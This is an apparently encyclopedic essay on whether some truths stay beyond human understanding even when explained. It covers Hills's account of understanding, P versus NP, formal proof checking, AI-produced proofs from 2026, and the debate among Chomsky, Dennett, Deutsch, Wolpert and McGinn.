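# Whether human understanding has limits, even when everything is explained

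## What the claim says and what understanding involves

Philosophers have long asked whether human understanding has limits. The strongest version of the question is whether some truths would stay beyond people even if someone who understood them explained them. Some philosophers think there are such truths. Colin McGinn argues that the way the human mind is built may prevent it from understanding how a brain gives rise to consciousness. He calls this cognitive closure. Others, including the physicist David Deutsch, hold that a person with enough time and the right tools can understand anything that has an explanation. The dispute became practical in 2026, when AI laboratories released mathematical papers that Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes as almost impenetrable to human minds.

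Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that people know things only as they appear to human senses and thought, never as they are in themselves. The German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond was similarly pessimistic. In 1872, he told a congress of German scientists "ignoramus et ignorabimus" (we do not know and we will not know) about the ultimate nature of matter and the riddle of consciousness. In 1880 he listed seven "world riddles", three of which he considered permanently insoluble. The mathematician David Hilbert disagreed. "In mathematics there is no ignorabimus," he told the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris in 1900, and in Königsberg in 1930 he extended the denial to natural science, declaring that we must know and we will know. Both men were arguing about what people will find out, which is a separate question from whether people could understand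 the answer if somebody else supplied it.

### The claim and its neighbours

The claim is that some truth has an explanation, but no explanation of it, however good, would bring any person to understand it. Successfully explaining that truth to one person would refute the claim for that truth. A student who fails to understand something, or a textbook that explains it badly, is therefore poor evidence for the claim. For example, Marco Carmosino, whose story opens Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), took a student seminar on the logician Kurt Gödel, "100% did not understand" it, and is now a theoretical computer scientist. Anyone who defends the claim has to rule out even explanations that nobody has thought of yet.

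The claim also becomes harder to defend with each aid the person is allowed, such as paper, a computer, ten years of training, or a team of colleagues who each master one part. A far weaker claim, that most people would not understand certain things in the time they have, is surely true, and it is the one that matters to a patient weighing a surgeon's advice.

Three other claims are easy to confuse with this one. The first is that people may never discover some truths because nobody happens to think of them, even though anyone could understand them once told. The second is that the evidence for an answer may be missing. No record survives of how many hairs Julius Caesar had on the morning he was assassinated, for example, but a six-year-old would understand the answer. The third is that some questions may be impossible for any reasoner to answer, human or not.

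Gödel and Alan Turing proved results of this last sort. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms and rules that a program could list, and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, leaves some arithmetical statements it can neither prove nor refute. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a tester existed, someone could write a program that applies the tester to its own text and does the opposite of the verdict, running forever if the verdict is "stops" and stopping if the verdict is "runs forever". Either verdict would be wrong, so no such tester exists. These results apply to every reasoner whose methods a program could carry out, and a cleverer teacher would not help, because the teacher has no general method either. They don't support the idea that some things are beyond the understanding of people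 in particular. Students follow both proofs, and so understand why the limits exist.

### What a person who understands can do

Whether an explanation has worked depends on what the listener should be able to do afterwards. The word "understand" covers several abilities, and people often have some without the others. Stating a truth is the least of them, since anyone can repeat that E = mc². Following means seeing, step by step, how someone else's explanation leads to its conclusion. Deriving means working out the answer or the explanation oneself. Checking means establishing that an answer is right, with or without seeing why. Explaining means putting the matter in one's own words. Having an overview means holding the main idea in mind as a whole, beyond the single steps. Without an overview, a reader can verify every line of a long proof and still be unable to say what makes the argument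 work.

The philosopher Alison Hills gives a more exact list in *Understanding Why* (2016). Let q be the reason why p is true. Somebody who understands why p can, in the right circumstances, do six things:

1. follow another person's explanation of why p;
2. explain in their own words why p;
3. conclude p from the information q;
4. reach a similar conclusion, p′, from similar information, q′;
5. give the right explanation, q, on learning p;
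6. give the right explanation, q′, on learning p′.

For example, let p be that ice floats on water and q that water expands as it freezes. A pupil who follows this explanation can repeat it straight away and, with a good memory, can go from the expansion to the floating and back. But this doesn't show that the pupil could predict what happens with candle wax, which shrinks as it sets, so that solid wax sinks in melted wax.

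An explanation can therefore give a listener the reason, and a listener who takes it in has followed the explanation. But the listener still has to develop the abilities to put the reason in their own words and to deal with new cases, usually through practice. Hills concludes that understanding why something is so differs from knowing why, which one person can pass to another simply by telling them. Paulina Sliwa disagrees in *Understanding and Knowing* (2015), arguing that understanding is a kind of knowledge and that testimony can pass it on.

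This disagreement affects what the claim about limits means. If understanding always takes work by the listener, no explanation produces it unaided, and the claim would be true even of an explanation of why ice floats. The claim is interesting only if a listener could still fail to understand after years of asking questions and doing exercises.

Hills's list rightly omits checking, since a person can check that p is true without having any idea of q. It also omits overview, which philosophers of mathematics come closer to including. An essay on AI and mathematics in Boston Review collects several of their recent accounts. One equates understanding a proof with reconstructing its underlying plan, and another equates it with having the abilities to reason successfully. According to the essay, no two of the philosophers agree.

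### Two small examples

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is easy to follow, though it was hard to find. A prime is a whole number above 1 that can be divided evenly only by 1 and itself. Multiplying all the primes on any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them. But every whole number above 1 has at least one prime divisor, so this number must have one that is missing from the list. No finite list of primes is therefore complete. For example, the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 gives 30,031, which is the product of the primes 59 and 509, neither of which is on the list.

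A twelve-year-old can follow this in a few minutes. Deriving it is much harder, because nothing in the question suggests multiplying everything together and adding 1. That step is also the overview, because anyone who remembers it can rebuild the rest.

Similar cases of the kind Hills has in mind are easy to find. A reader who has grasped the idea in Euclid's proof can adapt it to show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4, as 3, 7, 11 and 19 do. Given any finite list of such primes, the reader multiplies them together, multiplies the result by 4 and subtracts 1. The new number leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. It is odd, so its prime divisors leave remainder 1 or 3. If they all left remainder 1, so would the number itself, so at least one leaves remainder 3, and that one cannot be on the list. The same method fails for primes that leave remainder 1. If the list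 contains only 5, then 4 × 5 + 1 gives 21, which is 3 × 7, and both factors leave remainder 3. There are infinitely many of these primes too, but the proof needs a further idea, and a person may have followed Euclid's proof perfectly without being any closer to having it.

Anyone told that 8,051 equals 83 × 97 can check it by multiplying within a minute. Finding the factors by trying each prime in turn takes 23 divisions. The number theorist Carl Pomerance was given this problem in a school contest around 1960, with five minutes to solve it. In *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996), he recalls spending so long looking for a clever method that he had too little time left for trying each prime. One clever method is to notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7². A difference of two squares always factors, here into (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). This method both proves the answer and shows how someone could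 find it, while multiplying 83 by 97 only proves it.

### P and NP

Computer scientists study this gap between checking and finding in a general form. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, illustrates it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given 300 names, a program has only 44,850 pairs to look up. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many to try.

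P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. If the power is 2, doubling the input quadruples the time. NP is the class of problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate, such as the list of 300 names, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P also belongs to NP. The open question is whether every problem in NP also belongs to P, which would mean that whatever is easy to check in this sense is also easy to solve. Most researchers think the answer is no.

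Some problems have turned out to be easier than they looked. Computer scientists had known since the mid-1970s that testing whether a number is prime belongs to NP. In 2002, three computer scientists in Kanpur showed that it also belongs to P (MIT Technology Review, *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science*, 2021). Their test can show that a very large number with no small prime factors is not prime, without finding any of its factors.

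The certificates work only for yes answers, which limits what easy checking can achieve. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) gives an example. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long on a mathematical map. Anyone with the data could check the length by adding up the distances. Researchers needed another fourteen months, and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer, to prove that no shorter trip exists.

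Mathematical proof fits the same pattern. Deciding whether a statement has a fully written-out proof within a given number of lines is a problem in NP, because a proposed proof can be checked quickly. If P equalled NP and the algorithm were practical, machines could find proofs of reasonable length almost as easily as they check them. Fortnow points out that the algorithm could be too slow for anyone to use even if P equals NP, and that ordinary programs could still handle the cases people care about well if P and NP differ.

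Whether P equals NP is still an open question in December 2026, although two results from that autumn were closely related to it. One of them refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed around 25 years before. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions that involve at most three variables each. There are 2ⁿ possible choices. According to the hypothesis, the worst-case running time of any algorithm for 3-SAT grows at least as fast as some fixed number above 1 raised to the power n. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved it. OpenAI's algorithm is faster than every exponential of this kind but does not run in polynomial time. Some growth rates fall between the two. For large n, for example, 2 to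 the power √n is far smaller than any such exponential and far larger than any fixed power of n. If the hypothesis had been true, P and NP would have to differ, but its being false does not settle whether they do.

The other result came in November, when both companies proved that VP ≠ VNP. This is a counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations built from additions and multiplications, and theorists had regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). Experts disagree about how soon P ≠ NP itself might be proved. Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, whether by a human or a machine. Scott Aaronson feels for the first time that one may not be far away, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

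Impagliazzo was less pleased than some colleagues by the October disproof. Impagliazzo told the news agency AFP, in an interview published in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), that a human discoverer would have been much preferable, because a human could explain the thought process, which is "often more valuable than the solution itself". This fits Hills's list, since a reader who has the solution can check it and perhaps follow it, but knowing how somebody arrived at it helps a good deal with the next, similar problem.

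### Formal proofs and proof checkers

Ordinary mathematical proofs skip steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a formal proof includes every step. It is written in an exact symbolic language and starts from axioms, and each new statement follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program called a proof checker can therefore test it line by line. Lean is the most widely used proof checker among mathematicians.

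Kepler's conjecture shows why someone would write a proof out formally. The conjecture is that equal spheres can't be packed more tightly than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales completed a proof in 1998 with the help of a program of more than 100,000 lines, and after years of work the journal's referees "became exhausted and quit". In 2003 Hales started a project to write out the entire proof formally, which a team finished in 2014. Hales then said that the referees' opinion about correctness no longer mattered. According to Boston Review, nobody claimed that the formal proof had made anyone wiser.

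A checker establishes that the steps of a proof are valid, but people have to judge for themselves whether the formal statement at the end means what they take it to mean. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* passes on this caution from Anthropic's documentation of the VP ≠ VNP proof, which the company also ran through a second, independently written checker. The formal statement can differ from the one in the paper. OpenAI's formal proof against the exponential time hypothesis covers a slightly weaker time bound than the paper does, though still one strong enough to refute the hypothesis, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes. Comparing two statements takes far less work than reading a proof. A mathematician who has compared them, and who trusts the checker, has checked the theorem without following any of the argument.

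### Where a limit could come from

If some truths stay beyond people even after a good explanation, the obstacle must lie in the listener or the explanation. The most radical possibility is that the listener lacks a concept. Someone who doesn't know what a remainder is cannot follow Euclid, but a short lesson can fix that. A missing concept sets a limit only if no lesson could supply it, and McGinn suspects this is true of the concept needed to understand how the mind relates to the brain. His suspicion is hard to test because nobody can give an example of a concept that people are unable to have.

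An explanation may also have too many parts for the listener to keep in mind at once. "The book the student the teacher praised borrowed vanished" is grammatical and has only nine words, all of them easy, but most readers get lost in it because they have to remember three nouns until the verbs arrive. "The teacher praised the student, who borrowed the book, which vanished" is easy to follow, so the difficulty came from the arrangement. Such a difficulty would be a limit on understanding only if the parts depended on one another so closely that no rearrangement could reduce how many the listener must keep in mind at once.

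Length is a third obstacle. Each step may be simple while the whole is too long to get through in a working life. Philosophers call a proof surveyable if a person can read it through and check it in full. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 is not surveyable, since it runs to about 17 million lines by the count in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Somebody may find a shorter proof, but this cannot always happen. For any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, and any formula that computes a maximum proof length from the length of the statement, some provable statements have no proof within that maximum. Otherwise a program could decide whether any given statement is provable by searching through all proofs up to the maximum, and Turing's result implies that no program can do this. However, this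 limit applies to one fixed system at a time, new axioms can make some of the long proofs far shorter, and an explanation does not have to be a formal proof.

The remaining source is a false feeling of having understood. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People gave lower ratings after they had written out how the devices work. Someone with this false feeling, unlike someone who lacks a concept, can still understand the explanation if they notice the gap and go back, but people who believe they have understood have no reason to go back. The false feeling also makes people's own reports poor evidence of whether an explanation has worked, and a question about candle wax is a better test.

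## Rats in a maze: the argument from other animals

Nobody can name a concept that people are unable to have, but it is easy to name concepts that other animals lack. The linguist Noam Chomsky's standard example is a rat in a maze. Rats learn many mazes well, including ones that require alternating left and right turns. In a prime-number maze, the way out lies to the right at junctions 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on, and to the left at all the others. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, holds that no amount of training will enable a rat to run this maze, because rats do not have the concept of a prime number. He cites no experiment, but the prediction is plausible if running the maze means more than memorising it. A rat could perhaps memorise the first dozen turns, but unlike a person who had worked out the rule, it would not know to go left at junctions 14, 15 and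 16 and right at 17.

Chomsky thinks that people must have limits of the same kind as other animals. The genes that let a human embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and he sees no reason why minds should be different. Ants and bees navigate in ways that people can match only with instruments, if at all. Chomsky therefore calls the limits of human understanding a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. He thinks people should be grateful for them. An animal whose genes put no constraints on its growth would be a shapeless blob, and he expects that a mind without constraints would also achieve little.

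Chomsky bases his distinction between problems and mysteries on this. A problem is a question that people are able to answer, even if nobody has done so yet, while a mystery is one that the human mind is not equipped to answer. How parents pass on traits to their children was an unsolved problem until biologists worked out the role and structure of DNA, but it was never a mystery. The distinction depends on the species, so people may easily answer a question that is a mystery for rats. Chomsky does not claim to know exactly which questions are mysteries for humans, though he suspects that free will may be one. He compares the ability to do science with the ability to learn a first language. In his view, children learn to speak quickly because they are born prepared for certain kinds of grammar, and they could not learn a language with another kind as they learn their first. A mind prepared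 for certain kinds of theory would likewise miss others.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor reached the same conclusion without relying on rats. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that a mind needs some built-in structure to learn at all. Bricks lack this structure and learn nothing. Fodor found it hard to see how a mind could have such structure without some beliefs being out of its reach. He called minds with this limit "epistemically bounded" and thought that all minds are, whether or not they evolved.

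### The argument in steps

The biological version of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Minds are the work of biological organs.
2. Every biological organ has a fixed scope, so it can do some things and not others.
3. The minds of other animals are closed to some truths, such as those about prime numbers.
4. So human minds are probably closed to some truths too.

Two of the argument's best-known critics, David Deutsch and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, accept the first premise as readily as Chomsky does.

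The second premise is true of an organ on its own. A human stomach cannot cope with raw bitter cassava, which releases cyanide, but hundreds of millions of people eat cassava after soaking, drying or cooking it. This preparation happens outside the body and doesn't change the stomach. Similarly, a brain with a fixed scope limits what people can understand only if nothing outside the brain can make up for it.

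A fixed structure can also have a very wide scope. A computer's circuits are at least as fixed as any organ, yet the same computer can play chess, forecast the weather or check a proof, depending on its program. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) suggest in *The end of science?* that other animals may be like adding machines, which can only add, while people are like computers. Turing proved that there is a limit to what computers can do, but it applies to all of them.

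Michael Vlerick had earlier made a more general point against Fodor in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (2014). He accepts that the human mind has a built-in structure that rules out some ways of thinking, but he denies that people must therefore miss some truths, because the same truth can be thought in several ways. He imagines two creatures that keep track of points on a surface. One uses a pair of coordinates. The other divides the surface into squares, divides the one containing the point into smaller squares, and continues until the square is small enough. Neither creature can think in the other's way, but both can locate any point as precisely as they like.

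The example works because both methods happen to reach every point. A third creature that could use only whole-number coordinates would miss all the points in between. So Vlerick has shown that a constrained mind need not be subject to closure, but he doesn't claim to have shown that human minds are free of it. To find out, we would have to know what the constraints on human thought are and which truths, if any, they exclude.

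### Animals that cannot ask the question

The third premise is true, but its critics think the way animals fail to understand tells us little about people. Colin McGinn's example was that monkeys cannot grasp what an electron is. In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book, Dennett (1991) answered that a monkey cannot understand questions about electrons either, and so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". People do understand the questions that McGinn and Chomsky call unanswerable, or can at least discuss them at length. Dennett asked for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely cannot understand the answer.

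Dennett also thought the argument left out the most important biological difference between people and other animals. Through language, each human brain benefits from the work of many others, living and dead. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), he therefore called the comparison with other species "pseudo-biological". He pointed out that ordinary people now easily understand many ideas that the geniuses of their grandparents' generation could not have thought of.

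In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett extended the argument about language by imagining a library that contains every possible book. One of these books must be the best explanation of free will that anyone could give in under 500 pages of short, grammatical English sentences. If people can understand every such sentence, he asked, why could they not understand the book? One answer is that a reader can understand every sentence of a book and still have no overview of it, as with a long proof. Another is that even the best book might fail to explain free will, because the explanation might need a concept that no English sentence can convey.

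In 2003 the philosopher Uriah Kriegel turned Dennett's reply into a claim about logic, which *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument* (Bevandić 2017) describes in detail. Kriegel argues that a question is defined by its possible answers, so someone who could not understand any of them would not fully understand the question. Someone who understands "What is John's weight?" need not know the answer, but must know that "150 pounds" would be an answer and that "yes" would not. Rats do not worry about trigonometry, since they would need to understand some of it first. On this view, if people really understand a question, its answer cannot be a mystery to them in Chomsky's sense.

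Kriegel's rule is convincing for answers but much less so for explanations. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns whether two cubes of positive whole numbers can add up to another cube, or two fourth powers to another fourth power, and so on for every higher power. A twelve-year-old can understand both the question and the answer, which is that they never can, but following Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s takes years of university mathematics. Nobody thinks the proof is beyond all people, but it shows that the explanation, which is what the claim about limits concerns, can be far harder to grasp than the question and its answer.

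In *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (2016), Erhan Demircioglu defends the comparison with animals in another way, by pointing out that some closure in animals has nothing to do with questions. Some animals cannot see red, but not because they fail to understand questions about red. Other animals can smell things that people cannot, and they do not need questions to do so. If an animal can be closed to a property for reasons unrelated to language, then people may be closed to some property in the same way, even though they have language.

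This reply preserves the analogy but relies on a less troubling kind of closure. Bees can see ultraviolet light and people cannot, yet physicists understand it very well, including why human eyes do not respond to it. Someone who cannot perceive something may still be able to follow an explanation of it, unless the explanation depends on knowing what the perception is like.

Demircioglu also replied to Kriegel in *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*. According to Bevandić, one of the paper's examples is a person who can count only to 10 and whose only unit of weight is the kilogram. This person understands the question "How much does John weigh?" but not every possible answer. Demircioglu adds that failing to fully understand a question is no evidence against closure, because the same missing concept could prevent people from stating the question clearly and from understanding its answer.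 McGinn argues similarly in *Interrogative Closure*, suggesting that people have only a blurred view of the question about mind and brain.

Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) offers a better candidate for what Dennett asked for. Nagel starts from the fact that some adults have a permanent mental age of nine and can never understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. He imagines a world in which everyone is like this. These people have language and find out a good deal about their surroundings. One of them wonders whether there are truths that none of them could ever understand. A philosopher among them replies that the idea makes no sense, since they cannot say what such a truth would be. The philosopher is wrong, because general relativity is as true in their world as in ours. Nagel thinks we may be in the same position compared with some other kind of mind.

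The people in Nagel's story can ask why the moon does not fall and understand a simple answer, but they can never understand Einstein's. So being able to talk and ask questions does not guarantee understanding. However, Nagel built this limit into the story, and Deutsch would dispute that it would survive unlimited time and help. The story shows that the idea of truths that a whole population could never understand makes sense, but not that there are any such truths for people in general.

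Among critics of the argument from animals, Dennett accepts that some things may be beyond human understanding in principle, and Kriegel says that we cannot presume an evolved mind is free of every such limit. Demircioglu compares the argument with one by the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought that other planets might have life because they resemble the Earth in having sunlight and moons. Such an analogy is a reason to take a possibility seriously, but it gives little support to the conclusion that human understanding probably has limits.

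### Instruments, notation and other people

The cassava example has a counterpart in science. Boudry and colleagues argue that asking what an unaided brain can understand is as irrelevant as asking what unaided eyes can see. Instruments such as Geiger counters and radio telescopes turn things that people cannot sense into clicks and pictures. Writing stores more than anyone could remember, and mathematical notation lets people work with relations they could not picture. Climate scientists cannot work out in their heads how the atmosphere will respond to more carbon dioxide, but they can build a model, run it on a computer, and study the results.

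Working with other people also extends what one mind can do. Boudry and colleagues think it is probably true that no single scientist understands every detail of how physicists discovered the Higgs boson, but that the scientific community does. A 2015 paper on the particle's mass has 5,154 authors. Whether the community understands the discovery depends on what counts as understanding. It can repeat the work, correct it and build on it, but if each member follows only one part and trusts the others for the rest, nobody follows the whole. Such collaboration can extend what people can find out and check more than it extends what any of them understands.

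Boudry and colleagues also separate two limits that writers on the subject often treat as one. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) had called them representational closure and psychological closure. Representational closure means that people could never state the correct theory, while psychological closure means that they could state and use it but it would never make sense to them. The tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of the cube, illustrates the difference. Mathematicians can prove that it has 16 corners, 32 edges and 24 square faces, and work out the shape of its shadow in three dimensions, but it is doubtful whether any of them can picture it as they picture a cube.

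Quantum mechanics is a more important example. The theory describes the state of an electron with complex numbers, whose squared sizes give the probabilities of different measurement results. Its predictions are extremely accurate, so people are not representationally closed to it, but nothing in everyday life behaves as it describes. Richard Feynman, who won a Nobel Prize for work on it, said that nobody understands it. According to Boudry and colleagues, students begin by trusting the mathematics and have to calculate even simple results. Experts can estimate a result before calculating it, and they often sense that an answer is wrong before they can say why. They develop these abilities through practice, comparisons with ordinary waves, and sometimes a second formulation of the theory. Alison Hills treats the ability to handle new cases as a large part of understanding, so by her standard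 these experts have a good deal of understanding.

An older example of Chomsky's supports the opposite conclusion. Galileo, Descartes and their successors thought that understanding an event meant seeing how a machine could produce it, with parts that push on one another. Newton's theory of gravity had no such machine. The sun pulled on the Earth across empty space, which Newton called "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. Later physicists stopped looking for a machine without finding one and, as Chomsky tells it, lowered their aim from making the world intelligible to making theories of it intelligible. He thinks the mystery that troubled Newton remains and people have merely got used to it.

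But Newton's complaint about gravity was partly due to a flaw in his theory. In Einstein's general relativity, which replaced it, the sun curves the space and time around it, changes in that curvature travel no faster than light, and nothing acts instantly at a distance. This would not have satisfied someone who insisted on a mechanical explanation. Still, a theory can seem absurd because it needs improving, so the feeling of absurdity is poor evidence that people have reached a limit.

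To show how unreliable predictions about limits can be, Boudry and colleagues imagine alien scientists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens see that human brains evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and conclude that people will never understand curved space or quantum mechanics unless their biology changes. This conclusion is wrong even though the evidence is sound, since people have come to understand both with nearly the same brains. Boudry and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to prove that a subject is beyond human understanding would have to show that no combination of tools could ever help, including tools not yet invented.

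Nobody could meet that standard of proof even if the limit were real, so failing to meet it is weak evidence that there are no limits. The paper does not rule them out. It predicts that any limit will be gradual, with each step forward harder than the last. Eventually only a few people, or none, might understand certain theories, even though progress did not become impossible at any particular point.

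### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch goes further than the other critics. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. One strand of his argument starts from Turing's 1936 analysis of what a clerk does when calculating by rule. The clerk looks at a symbol, writes or erases one, moves to another place on the paper and goes on to the next instruction. Turing then described a single machine that, given the right program, can imitate every machine that works this way. A person can follow the same instructions by hand, and so, with a pencil, enough paper and enough time, can run any program that a computer can.

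Deutsch then argues from physics that a computer can simulate any physical process as accurately as one likes. Since a brain is a physical object, a person could go through the same steps as a thinking alien or AI, only much more slowly. An explanation can be written down in symbols, which a person can store, copy and work through. The cleverer being therefore has only two advantages, speed and memory, and people can make up for both with computers, as they have long done with paper. Deutsch concludes that people can understand anything that can be explained. He argues that claiming another being could have an explanation people would fail to understand, even with unlimited speed and memory, amounts to saying the world is not explicable, which he compares to believing in the supernatural.

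However, people can run a program without understanding what it does. Suppose an eight-year-old learns to look at two digits and write 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Engineers call this operation NAND and can build all of a computer's logic circuits from it. The child then follows a list of instructions, starting with two digits, A and B, which are both 1. Applying the rule to A and B gives C, which is 0. Applying it to A and C gives D, and applying it to B and C gives E, both of which are 1. The child applies the rule to D and E and writes down the result, 0, then applies it to C and C and writes the result, 1, to the left of that 0. The child has written "10", which is two in binary, and has added 1 and 1 without knowing that it was a sum.

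With enough pages of instructions, the child could test every step of a formal proof in the same way and correctly report that it is valid. But the child would be checking the proof without following any of it, and would be unable to say what the theorem is about. The same would be true even if the instructions simulated the brain of a mathematician who understands the theorem, because the child would still see only digits. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 about a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by using rules for handling the characters.

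Deutsch recognizes the difference. In *Creative Blocks* (2012), an essay for Aeon, he wrote that ordinary computers can already run any program, but that creating new explanations requires a special kind of program, which human brains have and which nobody yet knew how to write. Apart from its limited memory, a laptop has computational universality, the ability to run every program, but it lacks explanatory universality, the ability to create and understand every explanation. The argument from pencil and paper therefore cannot establish Deutsch's thesis by itself, because it shows that people could imitate any other thinker, while the thesis requires that they could understand what they were imitating.

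Deutsch points to other systems in which a small improvement greatly increased their scope. Pictures can stand for a limited number of words, but an alphabet can spell every word in a language, including new ones. Ten digits are enough to write any whole number, whereas a tally becomes useless for large ones. Deutsch thinks human thought made a similar jump when people became able to invent explanations, criticise them and replace them with better ones. He sees no point at which this process would have to stop.

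However, a process can go on forever without covering everything, an objection Chomsky makes directly to Deutsch. English has infinitely many sentences, none of them Greek, and there are infinitely many whole numbers, though most numbers are not whole. Similarly, decimal digits can express every whole number, but no finite string of them after a decimal point is exactly one third. We can identify what the digits leave out, but nobody has an independent list of all explanations to compare with the ones people can understand.

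The comparison with Greek partly supports Deutsch, because an English speaker can learn Greek, and a translator can put most of what a Greek book says into English. Vlerick also makes this point about different ways of representing the same thing. But translation works because both languages are human, which would not be true with an alien.

Nagel's imagined people can follow the rule for NAND, so with enough paper they could run any program. Deutsch could say that they would understand relativity, given enough time and patience. That is a bold claim, and nobody has tested it. Or he could say that they are not universal explainers. Then there could be people who talk, ask questions and learn, but whose understanding has a limit, and he would need some other reason to believe that ordinary adults are not like them.

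Deutsch's remark about the supernatural does not provide one. Chomsky's mysteries have natural explanations, which a differently built mind might find easy. Arguing that people must be able to understand an explanation because some mind can assumes that people are universal, which is what Deutsch set out to show.

Time is the other obstacle. Someone who applied the NAND rule once a second, for sixteen hours a day over eighty years, would complete about 1.7 billion steps. One core of an ordinary laptop processor runs about three billion cycles a second, and each cycle involves a great many such steps. Working through one second of a program by hand would therefore take more than a lifetime. Deutsch's answer is to use a computer. The computer would deliver the result, but the person would not have gone through the steps that led to it. To understand the result, they would need a shorter explanation,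 and some programs may not have one.

Adding memory or processing power to the brain itself might remove this obstacle. An enhanced mind might follow in a minute what nobody alive could follow in a lifetime. But even if Deutsch's thesis is true in the long run, future enhancements would not help anyone who has to understand an explanation today with the brain they have.

### Mathematics as a narrow tool

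Deutsch's argument assumes that explanations can be expressed in symbols. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute doubts that this is always possible. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), he points out that all human mathematics is made of finite strings of symbols from a limited stock. The statement "1 + 1 = 2" is a string of five symbols, and a proof is a finite list of such statements. Spoken and written language have this form too, and people developed language to talk to one another long before anyone did physics.

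Wolpert finds it suspicious that language seems just right for describing the laws of nature, which some writers consider luck. He imagines an ant that can describe the world only through scent trails and thinks itself lucky that scent trails are exactly what describing the world requires. Mathematics may seem to fit the world so well because people notice only the parts that it fits. Category theory, a single simple framework, unites most branches of mathematics, but even this might reflect the simplicity of mathematicians rather than of mathematics.

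As alternatives, Wolpert suggests proofs with infinitely many steps, or proofs whose steps form a continuous line instead of a sequence. Some mathematicians already write articles of ordinary length about logics with infinitely long sentences. These articles, like Euclid's proof about the primes, show that finite texts can deal with infinite things. But all the finite texts in a given language can be put into a single numbered list, and Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no such list can contain all the decimal numbers. Most decimal numbers therefore have no description of their own in that language. If some facts about the world were like these numbers, no book could state them. Deutsch could reply that such facts have no explanation and so do not count against his thesis. This reply works only if every explanation could be put in a book, which Wolpert questions.

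Wolpert's other arguments are less persuasive. One is that each of the billions of other species that have ever lived was unable to understand some part of nature, so humans very probably are too. He refers to a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, under which the chance that the next case will have some feature is (n + 1)/(n + 2) if all n earlier cases had it. With a billion species, the chance that humans are the exception is about one in a billion. But no other species has invented writing either, and the same calculation would make it almost certain that humans hadn't.

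Another argument is that brains use a lot of energy for their weight. Wolpert therefore expects natural selection to have given people barely enough intelligence to live as hunter-gatherers on the African savanna. The aliens in the story by Boudry and colleagues reasoned in much the same way and were wrong about physics. Wolpert knows that people have come much further than the argument suggests, and thinks this may be because technology and thought improved each other. However, he suspects that this has only enlarged the abilities people already had, without giving them a new kind.

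Dennett objected to the analogy because people can ask questions, which he took to be what sets them apart from other animals. Wolpert starts from the same fact. A paramecium, a single-celled creature, cannot ask a question or even have the idea of one. Wolpert wonders whether people lack something else in the same way, something as basic as asking questions and as necessary for understanding the world. They would not feel that anything was missing, just as a monkey is not baffled by electrons. The fact that people notice no such gap therefore doesn't show that there is none, but it is no reason to believe in one either. Wolpert admits that his essay, itself a finite string of symbols, may leave out whatever would settle the matter. The relation between consciousness and the brain is easier to argue about, because people do notice that something is missing there.

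## Consciousness and the brain: McGinn's argument

When someone stubs a toe, nerves carry signals to the spinal cord and brain, networks of neurons respond, and muscles pull the foot away. Physiologists can explain much of this by describing how charged atoms cross cell membranes, but nothing in that description shows why the toe hurts. By contrast, anyone who learns that water molecules slide past one another can see why water pours. Someone who knew every movement of every atom in the injured person's brain could apparently still ask why those movements come with a feeling, and why that feeling is pain instead of an itch. Anaesthetics stop pain by acting on nerve cells, so brain processes clearly matter, but it is hard to say how they produce experience.

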